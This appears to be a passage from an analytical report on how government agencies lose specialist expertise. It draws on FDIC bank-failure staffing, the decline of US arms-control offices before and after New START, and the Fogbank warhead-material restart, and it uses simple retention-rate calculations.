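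Dilution matters to an agency that shrinks in quiet years and plans to hire in an emergency. Its knowledge stock may be intact when the emergency starts, but output per person will drop when recruits outnumber the people who can train them. An estimate of its readiness should therefore include the average experience of the team that would do the work.

### Departures from the US government

Political Wire's *Nearly 1 in 5 Federal Workers Left Under Trump* (2026) quotes a *Washington Post* finding that about one in five US government workers had left since January 2025. Averaged over those 21 months, this is about 11% of the workforce a year, a rate that many organisations could survive, but the departures were uneven and agencies left many posts empty. Newhouse's *Agencies backfilled 20,600 employees who left government under the deferred resignation programs* (2026) reports that about 85%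 of those who left under these programmes, which paid staff for a period if they agreed to leave, had not been replaced by August 2026, so they had no successor to receive a handover.

Haddad (2026), in *The Federal Government Has Hired One Food Inspector This Year*, analysed the government's personnel data to August 2026. Overall departures in 2026 were back near their usual rate, and hiring was about a quarter below normal. Yet lawyers were resigning at nearly twice the highest rate recorded before 2025. From January to August the government had hired one food inspector, compared with nearly 300 in the same months of a typical year, and the tax service had hired one revenue agent instead of about 370. The tax service had also hired 822 tax examiners, all but one on temporary or fixed-term contracts. The government-wide average does not show that some specialisms had almost stopped recruiting.

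Turnover was also high among senior officials. *Trump appointees confirmed by the Senate are exiting their jobs* (Newhouse, 2026) reports record departures among Senate-confirmed officials and unusually few nominations to replace them. Political appointees typically don't stay long, so their exits are weak evidence of lost technical knowledge. But each departure ends relationships with foreign counterparts and company executives, who then have to start again with someone else.

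There is little evidence on how much such turnover harms the performance of public agencies. In the payroll study of state health departments, one of the few tests in an emergency, recent turnover predicted performance better than the retention of veteran staff did.

### How long agencies last

Some expertise is lost when whole agencies close. The political scientist David Lewis traced the government agencies that the United States created between 1946 and 1997 and found that about 62% had ended by 1997, contrary to the common belief that such agencies are immortal. Changes in political control were an important cause, and agencies were at greater risk once opponents of their founders came to power.

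If the government had created agencies at a steady pace and each had faced the same risk of closure every year, the 62% closure rate would imply a risk of nearly 5% a year, or somewhat under 40% over ten years. The real risk surely varied with an agency's age and legal basis. Closure also doesn't always destroy expertise, because a government may move the staff and their work into another department. Even so, anyone who plans for an agency to be ready in ten years has to allow for a substantial chance that it will no longer exist in its present form.

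### A full cycle at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation

When a US bank fails, specialists at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) find a buyer for it, or pay the insured depositors and sell what is left. Bank failures come in waves separated by years of very little work, and the FDIC has published unusually full accounts of how it staffed two of these waves. The stakes are lower than in nuclear verification, but the staffing problem is very similar.

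The first wave of failures lasted from 1980 to 1994 and closed more than 1,600 FDIC-insured banks. *FDIC Resolution Tasks and Approaches* (Shibut and de Verges, 2020) reports that the agency's resolution divisions, which handled the failures, had 6,757 employees at the end of 1992, about a quarter of them permanent. The Resolution Trust Corporation, a temporary sister agency for failed savings institutions, had another 7,382. When it closed at the end of 1995, the FDIC had to absorb its remaining employees.

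Bank failures then became rare. The FDIC handled an average of five a year from 1995 to 2007, and none from July 2004 to January 2007. It froze hiring, let temporary contracts expire, paid people to leave and laid others off. By the end of 2007 it had 218 resolution staff, 3% of the 1992 number. Managers knew that a sudden wave of failures could leave them short of staff. They accepted the risk because it seemed remote, they faced outside pressure to save money, and they worried about keeping idle specialists engaged.

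The 218 had been at the agency for an average of 21 years, and many remembered the earlier crisis vividly. *Bank Resolutions and Receiverships*, a chapter in the FDIC's official history of the later crisis, describes the agency's preparations, which included simulations of large-bank failures, new systems for giving bidders information online, and a programme to train employees from other divisions in resolution work. In 2005 the agency also obtained permission to waive some restrictions on rehiring retirees in a crisis.

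When the crisis came in 2008, it developed faster than any of these plans had allowed for. Nearly 2% of all banks had failed by its second year, a level that the previous crisis took more than eight years to reach. The FDIC raised its authorised resolution staff from 227 to 339 in June 2008 and to 825 by September, but it had only 259 people at work in September, when Washington Mutual became the largest bank ever to fail in the United States. The banks the FDIC dealt with in 2008 held half of all the failed-bank assets of the six-year crisis, so the small team that had stayed through the lull had to do much of the most consequential work.

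Staff numbers peaked in 2011 at more than 2,100, over 80% of them temporary, after the agency had reviewed more than 25,000 applications. Just over 60 of the staff, about 3%, were rehired retirees, whom the FDIC singles out as especially valuable because they could start useful work at once. The Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that studies the federal workforce, reports that many of the temporary staff had also been regulators or liquidators in earlier downturns. This experience probably spared the agency some of the dilution that López and Suñé saw in the codfish plant.

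The cross-training programme failed because it relied on borrowing bank supervisors, who had more work of their own during the same crisis. Other agencies could easily overlook this risk. Contractors filled part of the gap and accounted for 60% of the cost of winding up failed banks in 2008, but the agency did not have enough staff to review their contracts quickly. It paid some bills late and thinks some assets may have lost value because the people managing them were overworked.

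Old knowledge both helped and hindered the agency. Senior staff had expected to handle large failures with temporary "bridge banks" and to dispose of assets through complex securities. But buyers for the securities disappeared, and the agency used bridge banks only three times. For 304 of the 489 failures, it instead used loss-sharing, in which the FDIC covers part of a buyer's future losses. The agency had invented this method in 1991, near the end of the previous crisis, but its veterans had not expected to use it much in the next one.

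The FDIC considers its handling of the crisis successful overall, and insured depositors did not lose money, but the lessons it drew were mostly about preparation. It concluded that it might have done better to build larger and more flexible systems, contracts and staffing during the lull. It suggested approving organisation charts and job descriptions in advance, and looking for warning signs that would justify hiring early, even at the risk of temporary overstaffing. Such signs had appeared by early 2007, when its monitoring system began to flag more troubled banks. After the crisis it raised its normal level of resolution staff.

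The FDIC did not fully retain these lessons. Three large regional banks failed in the spring of 2023. *FDIC Readiness to Resolve Large Regional Banks* (2025), a report by the agency's Office of Inspector General, found that the FDIC had been ill-prepared and had not fully met its needs for staff and technology, according to the ABA Banking Journal. In 2025 the agency cut its workforce by a fifth, from about 6,300 to 5,000. By February 2026, 797 of the remaining employees could retire, according to Banking Dive, and the inspector general was again warning of lost institutional knowledge.

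The FDIC case suggests that a small core of veterans can go well over a decade without losing the knowledge needed to direct a response. But they can't preserve the capacity to carry one out, and the FDIC took about three years to reach full strength. A banking crisis lasts long enough for late recruits to be useful, though other emergencies may not.

### A rule for adjusting the rate

The starting point here is the 85% a year proposed earlier for a body with little of its main work to do. That figure comes from car-parts suppliers and already includes their turnover, so the analyst has to take this out before putting the agency's own turnover in. The suppliers' turnover is unknown. If they lost 10% of their experience each year through departures, and half of that had passed to colleagues or into routines, turnover cost them 5% of the stock. Dividing 85% by 95% gives about 90% for the share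 that would have survived had everyone stayed. The rule is then

agency's yearly retention rate = 0.90 × (1 − share of experience that leaves × share of it not handed over)

The analyst should measure the share of experience lost by counting years of relevant work or emergencies handled, not people. For example, a team might have two veterans with 20 years of experience each and eight recruits with two and a half years each. If one veteran resigns, the team loses 10% of its people and a third of its experience.

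David and Brachet's results help estimate the share not handed over. One quarter after a paramedic leaves, the company has 37% of that person's experience instead of the 77% it would have had without the departure, a loss of about half. After a year it has 2% instead of 35%, a loss of nearly everything. A value close to one therefore suits a body whose experts work alone and leave little behind. One-half is a reasonable guess for a body with good records, overlapping appointments and former staff who still answer questions, but no one has measured it.

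| Experience that leaves each year | Kept each year if half is handed over | Kept after five years | Kept each year if none is handed over | Kept after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 88% | 52% | 86% | 46% |
| 10% | 86% | 46% | 81% | 35% |
| 20% | 81% | 35% | 72% | 19% |
| 30% | 77% | 26% | 63% | 10% |
| 45% | 70% | 17% | 50% | 3% |

The last row uses the highest rate of senior departures among British departments in 2016–17. A body that lost nobody would keep 90% of its expertise each year, or 59% after five years. The rule can also explain the faster loss in aircraft production, where 61% was kept each year, if departing workers took about a third of all experience with them annually and handed none of it over. That is plausible given how often Lockheed's workers changed jobs.

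The assumption about the suppliers is the weakest part of the calculation. If their turnover was really 20%, the figure for a body that keeps all its staff would be about 94% instead of 90%. The yearly rates in the table would rise by two to four percentage points, and the five-year figures would rise by roughly a quarter.

A sudden cut, like a reorganisation, needs a one-off deduction in the year it happens. If the people who left the FDIC in 2025 had average experience, the agency's stock of expertise fell that year to 81% of its previous level with good handovers and to 72% without them. If most of them were veterans, it fell further.

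For hands-on procedures that nobody has practised, the half-lives of 6.5 months for accuracy and 13 months for speed are a better guide than the rule, even if every member of the team is still there. The rule also excludes the risk of closure. An analyst should state that risk separately, because an average across working and abolished agencies would not describe either kind accurately.

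## Checking the estimate against arms control after the Cold War

The range proposed so far, in which an institution keeps 85% of its knowledge stock each year, or 61% if it forgets quickly, is based on evidence from firms. American arms control provides a way to check it against evidence from government. The United States built up a corps of specialists during the Cold War, gave many of them little to do afterward, and needed them again in 2009 for a treaty with Russia. If the rates are roughly right, the expertise should have been badly depleted by then.

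### A small agency with one job

The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) opened in 1961 under President Kennedy. Thomas Graham, its general counsel for many years, explained to a Senate subcommittee why it was separate from the State Department (*A Return to Arms Control and Non-Proliferation Process*, 2008). He said the department exists to foster good relations with other countries, and accusing Russia of violating a treaty or pressing Pakistan about its nuclear programme gets in the way of that. ACDA's director could take such matters to the president. In the 1960s the agency pushed for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) against the State Department, which wanted a shared nuclear force with NATO allies. It later worked on the agreements that limited Soviet and American missiles, and on the bans on chemical weapons and nuclear tests.

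It did this with a staff of no more than 250 posts at any time, according to the Foreign Service Journal (2009). If a dozen specialists in one subject leave an organisation that small, they can take most of its expertise on that subject with them.

ACDA had already survived a deep cut in 1973, when the Nixon White House took away 30% of its budget and reduced it to a research and support role after a senator attacked the first strategic arms agreements. A new director, Fred Iklé, rebuilt it within a few years. Graham thinks he could do this because the agency's structure had stayed in place. Graham does not say how many specialists left, so the episode gives no rate of loss, but it suggests that an institution can recover from a few bad years if its legal existence is not in doubt.

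### The fight over abolition

The decline that ended in ACDA's abolition began well before the Cold War was over. The Stimson Center's *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* (1992) describes fourteen years of decline, starting around 1978, when American negotiators had plenty of work. By 1992, the most influential advisers on arms control worked in the State Department, as did most of the ambassadors who led negotiations. ACDA struggled to recruit for its top jobs and had lost experienced staff in many areas.

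Those people had often moved to other parts of the executive branch, though. The Stimson Center found arms control expertise "broadly diffused" across the government by 1992, with ACDA ahead only in a few fields such as chemical disarmament and nuclear non-proliferation. The government therefore lost less expertise than the agency did. ACDA still mattered a great deal in the fields where it was ahead. The Stimson Center doubted that countries would have completed the Chemical Weapons Convention without the agency's technical knowledge and institutional memory.

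John Tierney, who had worked at ACDA from 1981 to 1993, argued for closing it in *Abolish the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* (1995), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation. He wrote that the Soviet Union was gone, that the treaties already signed would take decades to carry out, and that too little remained to negotiate to justify a separate agency costing $61.2 million a year. He also thought it wrong to pay an agency to advocate arms control as the preferred way to protect a country, when it is one of several. He proposed that the State Department take over negotiations, the Pentagon implement treaties, and the Energy Department handle nuclear testing. Two small commissions, staffed partly by ACDA's experts, would oversee verification and proliferation.

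Tierney's proposal to abolish the agency could have preserved most of its expertise if the specialists moved with their work, and Tierney expected them to be more useful elsewhere. The proposal's weak point is its forecast that the era of large negotiations was over. It made no provision for keeping a negotiating team in case the forecast was wrong.

Republicans won control of Congress in November 1994, and Senator Jesse Helms, the new chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, set out to merge ACDA into the State Department. The threat damaged the agency long before the merger. Stephen Ledogar, then ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, recalled that the best people began to leave because they saw no future there. His account is in an oral history published by ADST, an association that records the memories of American diplomats. By early 1997 all four of ACDA's assistant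 directors had gone, and Graham saw no prospect of the Senate confirming replacements while Helms was chairman. The White House then gave up the agency's independence as one of its concessions to get a Senate vote on the Chemical Weapons Convention.

The merger itself, on 1 April 1999, was gentle by comparison. Dean Rust, a non-proliferation specialist who had been at ACDA for more than 25 years, told ADST that about 200 of its staff joined 50 or 60 people already working on these subjects in the State Department, and that nobody lost a job. Officials on the department's country desks, who had been free to ignore Rust before, now listened to him. But his field narrowed. At ACDA he might offer a view on 15 topics in a week. At the State Department he had to choose between treaties and nuclear export controls, although he had spent years on both.

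ACDA's leaders had bargained hard over the terms. The new under secretary for arms control was to attend National Security Council meetings on the subject and could send the president a dissenting memorandum, which the secretary of state had to forward. John Holum, the agency's last director, believed at the time that these terms would preserve what mattered. Fourteen years later, in *Revisiting Arms Control Organization, Again*, he concluded that they had failed. The direct line to the president had weakened, and the technical staff was shrinking as people retired or left in frustration and recruitment was slow. He thought some losses were probably permanent, including ACDA's legal office, which had kept an exhaustive record of past negotiations and knew each treaty's terms better than anyone else.

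### A bureau in search of work

More people in the State Department worked on arms control and proliferation after the merger. By 2004 three bureaus shared the work and employed more than 350 people, although the count may include some support staff whom Rust left out. The State Department Office of Inspector General's *The Bureau of Arms Control* (2004) found that the staff were badly distributed, because the non-proliferation bureau had too much to do while the arms control bureau was "largely in search of work".

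The arms control bureau had 102 authorised posts, 15 of them vacant. Its delegates to the treaty commissions in Geneva had once spent months there each year and now spent a few weeks. The only new nuclear treaty since the merger was the Moscow Treaty, a three-page document that a few senior officials had negotiated among themselves. The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which cut long-range nuclear weapons, had run to hundreds of pages. The office for strategic negotiations had joined the department almost intact because officials expected talks on a third START treaty. The talks never took place, and in five years the office shrank by half, to a director and seven others, one of whom had been on loan to the bureau's front office for three years.

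Yet the Office of Inspector General judged that the bureau still had "considerable negotiating expertise". Several members of the START team still worked there 13 years after the treaty was signed, as did the principal American negotiator of the Chemical Weapons Convention. But the bureau was losing its younger staff, who saw more interesting work and better prospects elsewhere. A bureau in that condition can seem healthy for years, then lose much of its expertise when its veterans reach retirement age together. Assuming a constant yearly rate of loss would overstate the early losses and understate the later ones.

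The bureau's chemical and biological weapons office had 15 staff, all with enough work, and had recently helped to dismantle Libya's chemical arsenal. It had gone through the same merger as the strategic negotiations office and answered to the same managers, but it had a treaty in active operation, which the United States had ratified only in 1997. The comparison between the two offices is imperfect, since political leaders also took more interest in chemical weapons at the time. Still, it supports the idea that regular work protects expertise even when the institution around it is in poor shape.

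The office for conventional forces in Europe gave its staff practice by having six of them take turns in Vienna, five weeks at a time. This kept the negotiators there up to date on thinking in Washington and gave the experts in Washington recent experience of the talks. Travel cost about $255,000 in 2003. The Office of Inspector General acknowledged that staff valued the arrangement but recommended checking whether a permanent post in Vienna would be cheaper. It also found that offices in the bureau did not consistently archive their files each year, although the rules required it.

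### The 2005 reorganisation

The inspector general recommended merging the arms control and non-proliferation bureaus, and Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice announced the merger in July 2005. The new bureau opened on 13 September. Offices for strategic and conventional arms control went instead to an enlarged verification bureau, although the inspector general had wanted that bureau to shrink.

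Rust retired at the end of that month, after more than 35 years, and the Arms Control Association published his account of the reorganization, *Reorganization Run Amok*. On the day the new bureau opened, three of its offices had no employees. A panel of political appointees met in secret to choose acting directors for the bureau's 12 offices. For five of them, including those handling the NPT, Iran and North Korea, the panel chose people who were not career civil servants from the two old bureaus, passing over some civil servants with more than 20 years' experience. Many veterans then left. Rust described the offices that had handled the NPT, Iran and North Korea as "mere shadows of their former selves", and argued that some officials had wanted this result because they had little faith in treaties.

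Rust was not a neutral witness, because he had been second in command of one of the offices that suffered. But the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, confirmed much of his account. GAO's *State Department* (2009) found that nobody on the panel had experience of the complex tasks a reorganisation involves. It also cited an e-mail in which a senior official with personnel duties complained that the panel had ignored or misinterpreted her office's advice. The department said it wanted to keep experienced people but set no target, so it could not show whether it had succeeded. GAO recorded employees' suspicions that politics had influenced appointments but made no finding about motive.

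GAO's staffing figures show how little a headcount reveals:

| Staff | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All posts in the affected bureaus (2004 and 2008) | 440 | 434 |
| Senior executives (2004 and 2008) | 27 | 20 |
| Strategic arms talks with Russia | 22 | 4 |
| Multilateral arms control | 28 | 18 |
| Office overseeing the NPT and the International Atomic Energy Agency | 14 | 5 of the original staff |

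Total posts fell by just over 1%, while the staff for strategic talks with Russia fell by more than four-fifths, from 22 to 4. A senior official who had helped to run the reorganisation gave GAO the figures for Russia and for multilateral work as evidence of greater efficiency. If the Russia staff had shrunk at a steady retention rate of 85% a year, the same fall would have taken more than ten years.

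These are posts, however, and not everyone who had filled them left. According to Rust, the department moved its leading strategic analysts to other topics. GAO found that some senior staff had stayed on as employees or contractors. An analyst who now works on missile exports can still answer questions about START, at least for a while.

In the year after the merger, 12% of the new bureau's permanent civil servants left, compared with an average of about 8% across the department. On a civil service staff of a little over 200, the difference is eight or nine people. The office overseeing the NPT alone lost nine people through departures or transfers. If leavers had average experience and handed over half of it, then under the adjustment rule set out earlier, the bureau would keep about 85% of its knowledge stock after a year of 12% turnover. The NPT office would keep only about 61%, or 32%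 with no handover, a loss that would not be visible in the bureau's average.

### New START

START was due to expire in December 2009. The Obama administration opened talks on a successor in spring 2009, and the American and Russian presidents signed New START in April 2010. The talks took about a year, compared with nine years for the original treaty. A decade of decline therefore seems, at first glance, to have done very little harm. Even Holum, who argues that the merger failed, lists New START among the administration's major achievements.

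Much of the experience behind the treaty came from outside the shrunken offices at the State Department. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American delegation, had worked on former Soviet nuclear weapons at the White House and the Energy Department in the 1990s, and had then run the Carnegie Endowment's centre in Moscow. Edward Warner, who represented the Pentagon, had been an assistant secretary of defense under President Clinton. Both had kept up with the subject while the government held few such talks. Some of the START veterans the inspector general had found in 2004 were probably still available too, though the reorganisation had scattered them.

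Inspectors from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, a part of the Pentagon, kept visiting Russian missile and bomber bases until START lapsed. Inspections resumed under New START in April 2011, after a break of about 16 months. The negotiators could also draw on START's definitions, inspection procedures and formats for exchanging data. Revising a treaty is easier than inventing one, so the difference between one year of negotiation and nine is a poor measure of skill.

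The two governments had hoped to finish the talks before START expired, but they missed that date by four months. An inexperienced team could have caused the delay, but so could the two sides' wide disagreements over missile defence and sharing data from missile tests.

The knowledge-stock formula shows how much New START can tell us about the rates. The previous big strategic treaty, START II, dates from January 1993, about 16 years before the new talks. Suppose the stock had reached its ceiling by then, and that the amount of relevant work fell to some fraction of its old level and stayed there. One-fifth is a reasonable guess for the diplomats, whose sessions in Geneva had shrunk from several months a year to a few weeks. The share of the 1993 stock left in 2009 would be:

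| Retention rate | With no further work | With one-fifth of the old workload | With half of the old workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61% a year | under 0.1% | 20% | 50% |
| 85% a year | 7% | 26% | 54% |
| 90% a year (nobody leaves) | 19% | 35% | 59% |

With no further work, the estimate depends heavily on the choice of rate. But even modest continuing work brings the three estimates close together, because after 16 years the stock of expertise depends mostly on how much new experience is added. New START therefore can't be used to tell whether 61% or 85% is the better figure. It is evidence against applying either rate as if all practice had stopped in 1993. It also suggests that carrying out an old treaty preserves much of what a government needs to negotiate the next one.

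### The 2025 layoffs and the end of New START

The department reorganised these bureaus again in 2010, and in April 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced a further merger. Kimball (2025), in *State Reorganization to Merge Arms Control, Nonproliferation Offices*, reports that the plan put arms control and non-proliferation under one assistant secretary instead of two, as part of a wider overhaul that would cut the department's US-based staff by 15%. Rubio argued that a bloated bureaucracy stifles innovation. Current and former officials told Kimball that senior leaders would have less time for each subject, and that cuts and retirements could erode specialised knowledge.

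Schwartz and Wier (2025), two former deputy assistant secretaries, were less worried by the merger. In *One Beneficial Idea in the Trump Administration’s Plans*, they pointed out that both bureaus had offices for biological weapons and for multilateral nuclear affairs, and that foreign diplomats found the division hard to understand. They thought that losing one assistant secretary would not undermine the work, and that money and support for the staff would matter much more than the organisation chart. In their view, the real obstacle to arms control was Russia and China's lack of interest.

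They are probably right about the obstacle, since no amount of American expertise can produce a treaty that Moscow and Beijing don't want. But a government also has to consider whether it could negotiate one if the other side's attitude changed, and interest can revive quickly, as it did in Russia and the United States in 2009. Foreign disinterest also adds to the loss of expertise, because it leaves specialists with nothing to negotiate.

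On 11 July, after Schwartz and Wier had written in June, the department sent out layoff notices as part of the merger. By Schwartz and Wier's test, the result was worse than the new chart implied. In The Foreign Service Journal (2025), a chemical and biological weapons adviser with a doctorate in physical science describes losing a job that included managing more than $50 million of non-proliferation projects. The adviser's office had to stay on the chart because a statute had created it, but the layoffs removed virtually all its working-level federal posts. Similar offices in the same bureau lost nobody. This is one person's account, and contractors may have remained, but it describes an office that exists in law and can do very little. The department also reportedly dismissed the staff of its multilateral nuclear affairs office, which worked in a field where the 2005 reorganisation had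 done great damage.

New START expired in February 2026, but the pandemic had halted its inspections in March 2020, and they had not resumed when Russia suspended its participation in 2023. By December 2026, American inspectors had gone six years and nine months without a New START inspection in Russia. If they retained 85% of their inspection experience each year, about a third of it would remain. At 61% a year, 4% would remain, and if nobody had left, about half would. Exercises and inspections under other agreements will have slowed the loss, but the gap is already five times as long as the one before New START. The Arms Control Association's *The Vanishing Infrastructure of Arms Control* (2026) lists trained staff, routines, professional relationships and the capacity to prepare for negotiations among the things the United States has lost.

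Demand may be returning all the same. President Trump pressed for nuclear reductions around a November summit with Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, though Höller (2026) rated the prospects as low in *Trump seeks nuclear cuts at summit with Putin and Xi*. The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026) relayed a report that the three countries were discussing a commitment to restrict artificial intelligence in their nuclear arsenals. On 20 November, Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov said the conditions for formal disarmament talks were still missing, according to Vedomosti's *Рябков* (2026). Narrower talks seem more likely, and the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that some are planned.

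Leaders can agree on a short declaration with the help of a few senior officials, as they did for the Moscow Treaty. Negotiating limits that inspectors can check would take a much larger team. The Americans who negotiated New START are now 16 years older, and China has never been a party to a treaty of this kind, so even the veterans would have little experience to draw on when negotiating with China.

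### Disuse and deliberate removal

Some of the losses since 1993 fit the idea that expertise fades when it isn't used. Negotiators had fewer sessions to attend, managers left posts empty, and young staff went elsewhere. The best-measured example is the strategic negotiations office, which shrank by half between 1999 and 2004.

The sharper losses resulted from the department's own decisions. It cut the staff for strategic talks with Russia from 22 to 4, and in 2025 it dismissed specialists who had work to do. The NPT office is an especially clear example. On Rust's account, its people left after a badly run reorganisation had passed them over. They did not leave for lack of work, since non-proliferation was the overworked side of the department in 2004.

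Expertise can also go unused because leaders choose not to use it. Tierney thought that little remained to negotiate, but Rust found the arms control bureau's complaints of a light workload puzzling, because President Bush had supported several negotiations within its responsibilities. Holum blames John Bolton, the under secretary from 2001, who disliked formal treaties and relied on officials who shared that view while other offices languished. The inspector general then found idle staff and recommended a merger, which drove out people who had been busy. The idleness was real, but Holum called the problems the inspector general found "self-inflicted wounds".

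Regular exercises might have kept idle negotiators in practice, but they would not have helped specialists who had lost their posts. That is why some former officials, including Holum, want a new agency with protected funding.

### What half-life fits the record

Nobody tested American negotiators in 1993 and again in 2009, so the half-life of their expertise can't be estimated directly, as it was from Lockheed's labour hours. The closest evidence is that the strategic negotiations office lost half its staff in five years, or about 13% a year. At that rate, the adjustment rule gives a yearly retention rate of 84% (a half-life of about four years) if leavers handed over half of what they knew, and 78% (just under three years) if they handed over nothing. If the leavers were mostly junior, with half the average experience, the half-life rises to about five years.

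This is close to the 4.3 years implied by the 85% starting assumption, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The rule already includes a figure from car-parts suppliers for how much knowledge fades when everyone stays, so only the staffing part of the result is new evidence. That part comes from one office, which shrank from about 16 people to eight. The inspector general's 2004 findings would fit a half-life anywhere from three to ten years. The 17-month half-life implied by the Lockheed rate is harder to accept for gradual loss. It would have left about 0.2% of the original knowledge 13 years after START was signed, yet the inspector general still found a good deal of negotiating expertise in the bureau.

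The fast rate does resemble what happened when the department deliberately cut posts. It went from 22 posts in 2004 to 4 in 2008, which is equivalent to keeping 65% a year. The reduction makes more sense as a single deduction in 2005, though, because much less changed in the years on either side.

Combining the two kinds of loss gives an estimate that the State Department's own strategic negotiators had only 3% to 13% of their 1999 stock of expertise left by 2009, depending on how much people handed over. This includes five years of gradual decline, the 2005 cut and four more years at 85%. The United States still negotiated New START. The estimate could be too low, but a simpler explanation is that most of the relevant knowledge was by then in the Pentagon, the Energy Department and think tanks, and among former officials willing to return. Counting only the expertise in the responsible office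 will underestimate what a government can do if people outside that office are still working on the subject and the government can bring them back quickly.

The American record gives no reason to abandon 85% a year for gradual loss in a specialist office, and some reason to doubt anything as low as 61%. Reorganisations need a separate allowance. Kimball counts four reshuffles of these bureaus between the late 1990s and 2010, and the 2025 merger was the fifth. Since ACDA closed, the bureaus have gone ten years without a reorganisation only once, between 2010 and 2025, so a plan should not rely on ten years of steady decline.

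## Pricing a gap: warhead materials, submarines and technology assessment

In 2004 the State Department's inspector general judged that the arms control bureau had considerable negotiating expertise, but nobody tested that judgment at the time. Such judgments are weak evidence. Specialists may overrate skills they have not used for years, managers have a reason to distort their answers if their budgets depend on them, and nobody can report losing knowledge they never knew they had. An organisation produces better evidence when it tries to do its old job again, because researchers can see when it first succeeded and how much it spent to get there.

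Lost expertise may explain only part of the cost of a restart, though, because poor management, new safety rules or untried software can also delay it.

### Could nuclear weapons be "uninvented"?

In a 1995 article in the *American Journal of Sociology*, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that nuclear weapons could be uninvented, contrary to what most people assume, because designers rely on tacit knowledge as well as the physics in textbooks. Physics Today's *learning to build the bomb* quotes their definition of explicit knowledge, the opposite of tacit knowledge, as knowledge that people can put into words or symbols and so pass on "by impersonal means". MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if everyone stopped designing and testing weapons for long enough, the tacit knowledge would die with the people who held it, and a government that wanted the bomb back would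 have to reinvent much of it. A version of the essay is the last chapter of *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie 1996).

Some of their evidence comes from the Manhattan Project. In a summary for The Independent, they recalled that its physicists expected the hard part to be producing the plutonium or enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner, who later won a Nobel prize, told Edward Teller that the Los Alamos laboratory was not worth joining because designing a bomb would be too easy. The laboratory grew to several thousand people, and much of their work was engineering that the physicists had expected to be simpler.

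The Soviet Union and Britain each took four or five years to test a nuclear weapon, longer than the Manhattan Project had taken, even though Soviet scientists had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from spies and Britain's team included people who had worked at Los Alamos. This is at best weak evidence that written instructions are not enough, because both countries also had to build the plants that made their plutonium.

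MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed several dozen current and retired staff of American weapons laboratories. Designers told them that computer programs could not predict a weapon's behaviour from physics alone. Designers had to judge which approximations to trust and how far a new design could safely depart from ones that had worked. They learned this over years of working beside an experienced designer and comparing their predictions with test results. The United States held its last nuclear test in 1992 and has since relied on stockpile stewardship, a programme of simulations and non-nuclear experiments, so the number of designers with test experience can only fall. But the interviewees had an interest in the matter, since laboratory leaders had argued for decades that the country would lose its skilled designers under a test ban.

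The main reply is that something invented once can be invented again, probably faster. Nobody at Los Alamos in 1943 had designed a nuclear weapon, yet the laboratory produced one in little more than two years. A later team would know that such a weapon is possible and would have far better computers. In the Nth Country Experiment, which began in 1964, the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information. Within three years they had a design that the laboratory considered credible. They did not have to build it, so the experiment did not test the manufacturing skills a real programme would need.

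MacKenzie and Spinardi accepted that reinvention was possible. The disagreement is therefore about how much time and money it would take, which depends on how much else has been lost. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the loss of tacit knowledge as one part of "unmaking" a weapons complex, along with the loss of its materials and institutions. No nuclear power has let all of these lapse and then tried to recover them, but the United States did let one material lapse.

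### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in the W76, a warhead that American submarines carry on their missiles. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee made the material in the 1980s. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that maintains the warheads, began a programme to extend the W76's life and needed more Fogbank.

GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) reports that the government had kept few records of how Fogbank was made, and almost everyone who knew how to make it had retired or left. The production facilities had closed in the 1990s and been dismantled, except for a small pilot plant. NNSA knew all this and listed Fogbank among the programme's highest risks. Its plan was sensible: build a new plant early enough to leave two years for relearning the process, practise in the pilot plant in the meantime, and develop a substitute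 that was easier to make.

NNSA then carried out little of the plan properly:

- **The new plant** opened about a year after its target date of March 2005. It was Y-12's first new manufacturing facility in 30 years, and NNSA and its contractor disagreed over which safety rules applied. The manager of the W76 programme had no authority over the construction.
- **The pilot plant** ran from 2000 to 2003, when NNSA moved the money to other warheads. Work resumed in 2004 and showed that certain techniques made a large difference to the quality of the product, but NNSA did less of it than it had planned.
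- **The substitute** was dropped in 2000. The Navy preferred Fogbank because it had a record in nuclear tests, and NNSA was confident of making it because it had done so before.

That confidence illustrates why opinion is a poor measure. NNSA had warned in its own review of an earlier warhead programme that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong.

In March 2007, six months before the first refurbished warhead was due, NNSA found problems in the final batches of Fogbank. It launched an emergency effort called Code Blue but still missed the deadline, completing the first warhead in September 2008, a year late. The Navy had to replace ageing parts in its old warheads while it waited.

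Los Alamos later explained the problem in "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained", a 2009 article in its own journal. *Curating the Stockpile*, by the campaign group Nuclear Watch New Mexico, drew attention to the article. An ingredient used in the 1980s had contained an impurity that the finished material turned out to need, and modern purification removed it. Investigators found this by comparing the old materials and process with the new ones. The original workers had not recorded the impurity's role because they did not know about it.

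This makes Fogbank an awkward example of tacit knowledge, since the veterans could not have passed on the secret in writing or in person. Continuous production would probably have exposed it, because the product would have changed when the ingredient did, and staff could have looked for the cause while they still had good batches to compare. Some abilities depend on circumstances that nobody has noticed, and interviews with retiring staff will not reveal what they are.

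GAO puts the overrun at $69 million. NNSA spent $22 million solving the production problems and $23 million developing a substitute after all. It spent the other $24 million keeping Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles the warheads, on standby for a year and keeping its technicians in practice.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which opposed using Fogbank as an argument for new weapons facilities, interpreted GAO's findings to mean that poor planning and management were at least as much to blame as lost skills. The dates support that reading. The original schedule allowed 30 months between opening the plant and finishing the first warhead, and the work took about that long. NNSA had therefore estimated the relearning time quite well, and the year's delay matches the year it lost in construction. But it met that estimate only with an emergency effort, and it would not have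 needed to relearn anything if production had never stopped.

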